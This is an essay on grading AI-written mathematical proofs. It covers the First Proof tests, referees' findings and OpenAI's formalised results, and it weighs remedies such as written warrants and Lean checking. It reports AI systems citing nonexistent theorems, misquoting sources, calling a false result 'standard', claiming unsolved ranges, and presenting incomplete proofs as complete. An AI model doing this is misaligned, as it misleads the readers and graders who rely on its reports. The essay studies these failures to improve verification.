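ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's best attempt at question 2 shows how a proof can go wrong at the one step that matters. The question, by Paul Nelson, asks whether a single function W works for every member of a large family of mathematical objects. For each object in the family, there must be a function V, belonging to that object, for which a certain integral is never zero. Some AI answers chose a different W for each object, which makes the problem much easier. The best attempt avoided this mistake. It chose a suitable W and reduced the problem, as Nelson's own proof does, to finding a V for which

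∫ V(g) ψ(−Qgₙₙ) dg ≠ 0

Here g runs over certain n × n matrices, and gₙₙ is its bottom-right entry. Q is a fixed number that depends on the object, and ψ turns each number into a complex number of absolute value 1.

An integral like this could be zero if the values being integrated cancelled out. The AI tried to prevent this by choosing V so that V(g)ψ(−Qgₙₙ) takes the same value wherever it isn't zero. To show that such a V exists, it relied on what it called a "standard Howe-vector existence result".

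No such V exists in general, and Nelson shows this with the case n = 1, where the matrices are single numbers. Up to a constant factor, V must then satisfy V(gh) = V(g)V(h), and the integral becomes a Gauss sum, a classical object in number theory. One of the smallest examples is an average over the remainders 1, 2, 3 and 4 after division by 5.

| g | V(g) | ψ(−Qg) = e^(−2πig/5) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
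| 1 | 1 | 0.31 − 0.95i | 0.31 − 0.95i |
| 2 | −1 | −0.81 − 0.59i | 0.81 + 0.59i |
| 3 | −1 | −0.81 + 0.59i | 0.81 − 0.59i |
| 4 | 1 | 0.31 + 0.95i | 0.31 + 0.95i |

The four products are all different, and since V is never zero, no choice of V can remove the unwanted ones. Yet they add up to √5, or about 2.24, so the integral is not zero. The conclusion the AI proof needed is true here, but its reason is false.

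The same obstacle exists for larger matrices. The "standard" result required V to be zero at one of the two matrices and nonzero at the other, which is impossible because multiplying a matrix by a nonzero number only multiplies V by another nonzero number.

To check this step, a reader would have to look up the result or try n = 1, and the word "standard" makes both seem unnecessary. The rest of the argument would convince anyone who trusted the phrase, because the reduction before it is correct and the integral isn't zero. Voevodsky's false theorem also failed in a simple case.

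### Thirty referees at Harvard

Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Williams designed a formal test for the second round. The test, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), used ten new problems from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the proofs. These proofs were at most eight pages long, and an independent expert refereed each one. The organisers ran every AI system themselves, from 28 May to 1 June, and allowed no human help.

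The test covered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that send a problem to publicly available models and usually call the models again to check the answers. Teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and from Princeton built the harnesses. The test left out Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because every model had to be publicly available (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The scores therefore describe the public systems of May 2026.

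Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, agreed to act as referees. They met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, and the organisers finished grading by 8 June. A typical proof takes half a year or more to review, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The answers carried random animal names, so the referees didn't know which system had written which. At least two referees read each answer and gave it one of four grades:

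- essentially flawless, where any remaining objections are about style
- minor revisions, for a few errors that somebody could readily correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that needs significant work
- reject, where the strategy cannot clearly be saved

When referees weren't sure whether a gap was minor or major, the organisers asked whether they would trust a mathematician who knew the subject to fix it, with "no need to review their correction". They also told referees to rate a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than minor revisions, however badly it was written or sourced.

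Under these instructions, a referee had to decide only whether a competent person could certainly fill in what a proof left out, not how much a proof may leave out. This largely avoids the disagreement over human-written arguments in the earlier studies. The five-line argument would pass this test, although most of the mathematicians in those studies rejected it.

The organisers graded 39 answers, because the ETH harness produced none for problem 6 after errors in its connection to OpenAI's model. These totals come from counting the editors' decisions on each problem. The first two grades are passes.

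| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus harness | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Princeton harness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. The best grade on two others was major revisions, and all four systems failed problem 4, in metric geometry. The Princeton team reported that timeouts had probably corrupted some of its runs, so its low score may understate what the harness can do.

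ChatGPT's ten answers cost about $12 each, but grading each one took two or three specialists, whom the organisers paid and brought together for two days. Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

### Where the referees disagreed

The referees mostly agreed on the grades, but their opinions differed in two cases. In one, a referee thought the ETH harness's answer to problem 1 was essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to follow. This disagreement did not affect whether the answer passed.

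The referees debated whether to reject the ETH answer to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The answer presented a crucial statement as a known fact and cited two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a proof would take substantial work, and the editors rejected the answer.

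The First Proof referees tried to fill that gap and found they couldn't do it quickly. Another referee might easily have accepted it, since the statement looked right to experts and a published paper covered part of it.

This agreement doesn't show that different graders would always reach the same verdict. Many of the failed answers had obvious faults, and others were presented as incomplete, which makes agreement easier. The referees worked in the same place and could ask each other for mathematical clarification, though each had to reach their own judgment. They also had only two days for proofs that could be hard to follow. One referee found the UCLA harness's answer to problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level but "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

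### How the proofs failed

The referees noticed that AI proofs often treated routine parts meticulously and passed quickly over the hardest step. The UCLA answer to problem 9 needlessly explains that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 covers easy material at length, then handles the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appeals to standard arguments, which the referees judged insufficient. The answer also cites several important works that have nothing to do with the claim. A referee who distrusts sudden drops in detail, as Greiffenhagen's interviewees do, would have stopped at the vague paragraph.

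Some answers cited theorems that don't exist. Problem 4, set by Larry Guth, asks for a bound on certain maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT's answer attributed almost exactly this bound to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, then deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such statement. All three referees spotted this, but a reader who didn't look up the paper would see a short, valid deduction from a respected source. In the first round, some answers to question 5 cited nonexistent lemmas, and one cited a nonexistent paper.

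Other answers cited real papers for results that aren't in them. In Problem 3, coins that each land heads with probability p are given weights that add up to 1. The task is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two coins must land heads, which happens with probability 0.352, so 0.4 fails. The difficult range is from 0 to 1/3. The people who set the problem could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that proving it up to 1/3 would be about as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

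ChatGPT's answer nevertheless claimed the whole range. It relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. The referees noted that even a slightly weaker form of the first lemma would settle another open conjecture. The UCLA harness, which uses the same model, relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one. An expert who knew about the conjecture could have doubted both answers before reading the lemmas, because the methods look too weak for the result.

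A misquoted theorem can differ from the real one by a single word. Problem 5 asks whether a quantity governed by an equation with random disturbances can have more than one stable long-run pattern. ChatGPT's answer needed a property to hold at every starting point, and it cited a theorem as proving this. The theorem proves the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions so rare that a random choice never hits them. For example, "x is not 1/2" holds for almost every number between 0 and 1, but not for all of them. The answer called the property at every point the "key point", so the misquotation hid the main difficulty of the problem. The editors' summary describes this error as subtle for a non-expert.

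Some false statements in proofs are easy to refute once a reader thinks of the right test. On its first page, the Princeton harness's answer to problem 4 states two inequalities about the boxes. One referee tested them by making every side of the boxes c times longer. This multiplies the left-hand side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right-hand side by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. Weinberger refuted the false lemma in question 7 of the first round by testing it on the map that shifts every point of the real line by the same distance. This map has no fixed points, so the lemma's method of detecting them should give 0, but it gives −1.

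Several answers solved a different or smaller problem. The UCLA answer to problem 4 proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. The Princeton answer to problem 6 split the proof into cases, proved an easy one, and then used an unjustified claim to conclude that the whole theorem holds. The Princeton answer to problem 10 replaced the definition of the property in the problem with an invented one.

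Failures were easier to detect when a system admitted its proof was incomplete, but the systems did so inconsistently. The ETH system made real progress on problem 4 and stated clearly that it hadn't reached the result. ChatGPT presented its answer to problem 5 as a complete and unconditional proof. Martin Hairer, who helped set the first round, told Johnson that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that an AI proof is right, and that AI "doesn't write in an honest way".

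Correct proofs also had faults that made them harder to check. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz. Two of them never cited his paper, though they reused its labels and in places followed it line by line. The third cited it without making clear how closely its proof followed his. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that one bibliography omitted the paper. The organisers said that journals would treat some of this as plagiarism. Without the references, readers also lack a published proof to compare with the new one, along with its diagrams, which mathematicians in that subject rely on.

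### Reviews of OpenAI's August proofs

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with a model's help, and the internal model then formalised the results in Lean, a proof assistant. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of individual chapters, with each chapter covering one result. It found no confirmed serious error in any main result, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because three of the ten chapters had only one assessment, several reviewers had not rederived every estimate, and the archive doesn't always show how much AI contributed to a review.

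Two reviewers disagreed about chapter 8, which proves an inequality about volumes. Neither found an error, but one asked for minor revisions, while the other wanted major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, which they distinguish from a confirmed error, a necessary step that nobody has justified, and missing detail that a reader can recover.

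The proof in chapter 6 was correct, but an early audit objected to a condition in a lemma and seemed to have a counterexample. The formula in the manuscript has a bar over one symbol, which makes it the probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the symbol became the probability of success. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the original page. Anyone who uses software to check mathematical papers could make the same mistake, and the resulting criticism would look reasonable.

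Later work made some of the results more credible without verifying their proofs. Chapter 7 shows that a problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately. Another mathematician, Song, soon proved a stronger result. If the definitions match, Song's theorem implies the result in chapter 7 even if the chapter's proof is flawed.

AI reviewers can also miss gaps that a stricter check reveals. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a paper whose arguments for two cases had gaps that several AI reviews missed. The gaps appeared on the second day of formalising the paper in Lean with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model repaired them, but a comparison with the manuscript a week later showed that part of the formal version still made assumptions that the paper did not. This is one author's experience, but it shows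 that several AI reviewers may agree only because they overlook the same things.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a claimed solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's proof concludes that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to formalise the result in Lean.

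According to the same report, nobody had independently verified the proof at that point and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but very hard to read. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing", but said that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

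These mathematicians stated their beliefs, and none of them claimed to have checked all 166 pages. Their belief may depend partly on the Lean formalisation, which can support the theorem even if nobody follows the written argument. But if mathematicians can't learn from a technically correct text, they gain little more than the result. The Clay Institute's two-year wait gives other mathematicians time to work through the proof, although OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

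## What gap-filling implies for judging AI-written proofs

One AI answer to problem 7 in First Proof's second batch repeatedly used the word "admissible" without defining it. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the Harvard referees took it to mean a condition in the problem statement, and that the proof was correct on that reading. The guess was reasonable, but it means the referees supplied part of the argument they passed.

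### Who has the missing reason

There is good evidence that readers of human-written proofs often make such repairs. Weber's readers made them at many of the harder lines, sometimes without considering the author's reason, though the arguments they read were short and all came from number theory.

A reader who then calls the proof valid is assuming that the author knew the missing reason. This is an inference, since few mathematicians have described their thinking this way. One exception is the grader who excused a student's jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", reasoning that nobody would write the rest of the page without understanding that step.

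A competent human author probably deserves the benefit of the doubt about a gap most of the time. People learn to write like mathematicians while teachers, colleagues and referees correct their bad steps, so fluent writing in a field is some evidence that the author knows which steps are safe there. Authors can also answer questions, but nobody has measured how often they would have a good answer, and Fallis argues that they sometimes haven't worked through a step.

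Fluent prose is weaker evidence that a proof is correct when a language model wrote it. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which can lack the quality that its appearance normally indicates. Tao, who helped lead the team behind the UCLA harness, also thinks that too much polish removes a useful signal. Human authors tend to leave traces of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times, and these traces show readers where to slow down. Losing them would be especially a problem for referees like those Andersen interviewed, who read closely only when something surprises them.

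The First Proof results fit this account. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, described some results as "standard" in its answer to problem 9 although they came from recent papers, and the referees accepted the mathematics. ChatGPT used the same word for a false result in its first-round answer to question 2, and the referees found one answer to problem 8 lucid although it left out the most important step. But these results come from a handful of systems, and nobody asked the same referees to judge human-written proofs with comparable gaps. The claim that a model's prose is weaker evidence than a mathematician's is therefore still an inference, though the false "standard" result and the invented citations support it strongly.

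If that is right, a grader who fills a gap in an AI-written proof may be grading their own repair. A sound repair does no harm if the grader only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it inflates the system's score if the grader wants to know whether the system can prove it. An unsound repair does harm in both cases, because the grader accepts a step that nobody has justified.

If an AI system writes the five-line argument, a grader who remembers the fact about primes will probably think the system used it. But if the system writes the same five lines when asked about 4, where the claim is false, the grader learns that the text wasn't evidence that the system had used the fact. The experiments on authors' names didn't test whether graders fill gaps this way for AI systems, because all the authors were human. To test this directly, researchers could show mathematicians the same incomplete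 proof under either a person's name or an AI system's name and ask them to write down the reason for each skipped step.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

Suppose a proof has ten gaps, and each hides a false step with probability p. The reader gives each gap a quick check that catches a false step with probability d, never objects to a true step, and accepts the proof if no check turns up an error. A gap gets past the reader with probability 1 − pd, and it contains no false step with probability 1 − p. If the gaps are independent, the share of accepted proofs with at least one false step is

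1 − ((1 − p)/(1 − pd))¹⁰

| Chance that a gap hides a false step (p) | Chance that the check catches it (d) | Accepted proofs with a false step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 2% | 50% | 10% |
| 2% | 0% | 18% |
| 5% | 50% | 23% |
| 5% | 75% | 12% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% |

These probabilities are invented, since nobody has measured p or d for human or AI authors. Still, the first and fourth rows show how much the author matters if the reader reads both the same way. The last row shows that to be as safe with the less reliable author as with the more reliable one, the reader has to catch about nine false steps in ten instead of five.

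The independence assumption is doubtful. The share falls if false steps cluster in a few bad proofs, because the reader then has several chances to catch each of those proofs. It rises if the reader's misses cluster, for example because the reader trusts any step the author calls standard.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is spread evenly, but referees found that AI answers often passed quickly over the hardest step. Suppose instead that nine gaps each have a 1 per cent chance of hiding a false step and the tenth has a 40 per cent chance, which is nearly the same total risk as ten gaps at 5 per cent. With the quick check, 28 per cent of accepted proofs contain a false step. If the reader checks the risky gap thoroughly enough to catch any error, the figure drops to about 4 per cent. When the risk is spread evenly, a thorough check of one gap only lowers the figure from 23 to 21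 per cent. So if the risk is concentrated, finding the hardest step and checking it thoroughly helps far more than reading every line a little more carefully.

### Objections to treating AI proofs differently

One objection is that the systems are improving. First Proof (2026) reported in October that ProofCouncil had answered nine of ten new research problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven. In June, ProofCouncil had passed six of nine and OpenAI's entry five of ten, although the problems and the grading scale were different. Better systems presumably leave fewer false steps in their gaps, which makes a reader's quick check safer. But readers may check less as they come to trust a system. In the table above, if a reader stops checking when p falls from 5 to 2 per cent, the share of accepted proofs with a false step falls only from 23 to 18 per cent.

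The writing has improved less than the mathematics. Referees gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average scores for exposition and judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers. Citations matter because they let a reader look up the reason for a step instead of guessing it.

Readers also learn from repairing proofs. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration as a young man, and says he came to understand how Bourgain thought by fighting his way through such texts. Readers can learn mathematics from repairing AI-written proofs too. This is a reason to leave some gaps for readers, but it doesn't settle whether a grader should pass a particular gap, because the grader's repair, however instructive, is not evidence about the proof's author.

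The most serious objection to a rule against gaps is that it would reject most human mathematics. A prompt for an automated grader in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) includes an "Inquisitor" with the motto "If it is not written, it does not exist." Even this prompt allows some gaps to be excused, because it adds a defender, who argues that some apparent gaps are slips that the solver's own definitions can fix, and a chief grader, who decides between the two.

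Graders therefore can't demand complete proofs. The argument from gap-filling supports a more modest requirement, that graders know which gaps they have filled and how well. This would also improve the refereeing of human authors, but it matters more for AI-written proofs, where readers can infer less from the author's competence.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does about a gap | What it leaves unsettled |
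|---|---|---|
| Write out each inferred warrant | Shows which reasons came from the grader | Whether those reasons are sound |
| Ask the system to expand the step | Puts a hidden step on the page | Whether the new text is correct |
| Give separate verdicts for "wrong" and "incomplete" | Stops an unproved step from counting as proved or as false | Which unproved steps are false |
| Use several independent graders | Gives each gap more chances of a proper check | Gaps that look routine to everyone |
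| Use automated checkers | Flags doubtful gaps cheaply | Whether the flags are right |
| Use a proof assistant | Leaves no gaps in the formal derivation | Whether the formal statement says what its author meant |

The most direct way to address the problem is to write out warrants. For line 4 of the five-line argument, a grader would write that the step needs the fact about primes and that the text doesn't mention it. Anyone reading the verdict could then see that the grader, not the proof, supplied the reason. The referees' note about "admissible" served the same purpose. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Martin Hairer, one of the First Proof setters, that authors who use AI should check the argument as an opponent would, trace its sources and rewrite it in their own words.

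The closest experimental evidence comes from the self-explanation training that improved students' understanding of proofs. The researchers tested the training, a short booklet, in laboratory and classroom studies of students' comprehension, but did not test whether it helps experts validate proofs. Experts already search for reasons more than students do, so they may gain less. Readers can also write down a wrong reason with complete confidence.

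The practical difficulty is the time that grading takes. One referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 and fix its faults. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some first-round solutions nearly impossible to vet. A grader could save time by writing out warrants only for the steps the theorem depends on.

### Asking for more, and saying what is missing

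A grader can also ask the system to write out the step. If the step is false, the expanded version will probably have to state something false, as the 4k+1 argument did, which gives the reader a specific line to check.

But the expansion comes from the same source as the gap, so it can also be fluent and wrong. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) gives mildly encouraging evidence from Euclid's *Elements*. It reports 26 confirmed faulty AI proofs across three runs. After the system received a summary of each error, but not the human proof, and tried again, no faulty proofs remained. However, these theorems have had published proofs for centuries, and the system had been told which error to avoid. A grader who asks for an expansion often doesn't yet know whether there is an error.

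An expansion also can't show what reasoning the system had when it wrote the first version, because it may have found a good reason only after the grader asked. That reason is enough to make the proof correct, but the grader should then credit the second answer and not the first.

Separate verdicts help when nobody can fill a gap or refute the claim it leaves unproved. Without them, graders must decide whether the solver has to justify the claim or the grader has to refute it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies that make opposite choices. For olympiad solutions, a missing nontrivial argument is a substantial fault even if the intended strategy is clear. For research problems, a gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, even when the omitted lemma is hard, unless the grader verifies that something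 is false. Under the research policy, a false lemma with a plausible sketch would pass whenever the grader failed to find a counterexample.

A verdict of "incomplete" avoids both mistakes, as long as the grading scale separates it from "wrong". The prompts in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) don't fully separate the two. "Partial" covers a non-central gap or meaningful progress, but a full-length proof with a central gap could get the same "Major Issues" grade as a false proof. The prompts do require separate grades for a submission's prose proof and its code, so a good grade for one can't hide a problem in the other.

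Graders also need to say how much knowledge a proof may assume. *QEDBench* (2026) uses two marking schemes, one based on the definitions in a particular undergraduate course and the other on what experts commonly know. The five-line argument could fail the first and pass the second. Weber's readers had to guess which kind of standard applied.

Scores can also reward a system for admitting it has no proof. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), First Proof's third batch used a correctness scale from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) says the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so clear writing could not raise the correctness score.

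### More readers and automated readers

In the earlier calculation with p at 5 per cent, a second independent grader cuts the share of accepted proofs with a false step from 23 to 12 per cent, and a third cuts it to about 6. The gains are smaller if the graders all skip the same routine-looking steps. Organisers could reduce this overlap by choosing graders from different fields, or by assigning each grader particular gaps to fill in writing.

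Running one automated grader many times is a poor way to check a proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (2026) describes a solution that a human marked 1 out of 7. GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, graded it 16 times under each of two prompts. It gave an average of 2.94 under a "blind" prompt and 7 every time under a fuller prompt with a marking scheme. The feedback under the blind prompt was that the solution asserted a key inequality "without clear derivation", while the feedback under the fuller prompt described the same inequality as "clear and valid". Whether the model treated the gap as a fault depended on the prompt, and someone who used only the fuller prompt would have seen 16 identical wrong grades.

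*When Does Longer Reasoning Help* (2026) reports better results. It compared an automated judge with a panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists on 50 proofs. The judge allowed minor local defects but failed any proof with a gap that mattered to the argument. It agreed with the medallists on whether the proof solved the problem in 48 cases, and the medallists passed all 36 proofs that it passed. With so small a sample, the true rate of wrong passes could still be as high as about 8 per cent. The judge also had a reference solution, which a referee of new mathematics doesn't have.

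A reference solution can also mislead a checker. In the study of Euclid's propositions, an AI judge compared AI proofs with those in Thomas Heath's edition and reported that three of the AI proofs were missing a case. Heath had proved more than the propositions required, and the experts ruled the three AI proofs correct.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) runs several checks and rejects a proof if any of them reports an error. On three sets of graded solutions, this method found more errors and improved the balance between catching errors and raising false alarms. It could still reject many sound proofs that have ordinary gaps. If three independent checks each wrongly object to one sound proof in ten, together they reject about 27 per cent of sound proofs. It is safer to use the objections to show an expert where to look than to reject proofs because of them.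 Tao similarly expects automated tools to be useful filters for journals, but doesn't believe they can replace human referees.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

In Lean, a proof step can't pass just because it looks right. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code. Automated tools may search for the small steps, but Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the resulting derivation against the rules of the logic. If a step is missing, the check fails, unless the code contains the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim provisionally, with a warning. Sienicki and Sienicki report that the files for OpenAI's ten August results listed no such placeholders in the main proofs.

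A successful check shows that the statement in the code follows from Lean's axioms, given the definitions and earlier results that the code uses. Tao points out that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Readers therefore don't have to credit the author with unstated reasons, at least inside the formal proof.

Lean can't check that the statement in the code is the one its author meant. Suppose somebody wants to formalise the theorem that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k+1. A correct version is that for every number N there is a prime p that is greater than N and has the form 4k+1. A careless version is that for every N there is a prime p such that, if p is greater than N, then p has the form 4k+1. The prime 5 satisfies the careless version for every N, because 5 has the form 4k+1. Lean would therefore accept a proof that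 uses only the prime 5, which wouldn't prove the intended theorem.

The mistake is easy to see in one sentence, but a research statement can rest on many definitions, each of which could be slightly wrong. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) considers the case where a model writes both a proof and its code, and the code starts from different premises than the proof. The paper describes this as unlikely, but says people would find the error extremely hard to catch because they know that a proof assistant has checked the proof. It recommends that a person compare the premises and the conclusion in the two versions. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise wrote of OpenAI's August results that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

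The formal proof may also differ from the written one even when both are about the right theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with its Lean code and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but the Lean check doesn't fill the gaps in the 166-page paper, so it isn't a reason to accept a hard step there.

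Some practical evidence suggests that formal checking helps. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it released in October, all three from the group without Lean proofs. *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (Roberts) also mentions corrections to papers in that release. Three withdrawals are too few to give an error rate, and readers may have looked harder at the manuscripts without formal proofs.

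For a result that other people will build on, a Lean proof with a carefully checked statement is the strongest of these remedies. Checking the statement and its definitions can still take an expert's time, but usually much less than refereeing the whole proof. Where no formal proof exists, a grader's time is probably best spent finding the hardest step, asking for it in full and writing down any reason that the text still leaves out. Automated checkers can help find that step.

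Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even if a machine has verified it. This is a standard for publication, and a grader who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can reasonably set it aside. But it would mean that readers of AI-assisted papers could ask someone why a step is true and get an answer, which fluent prose doesn't guarantee.
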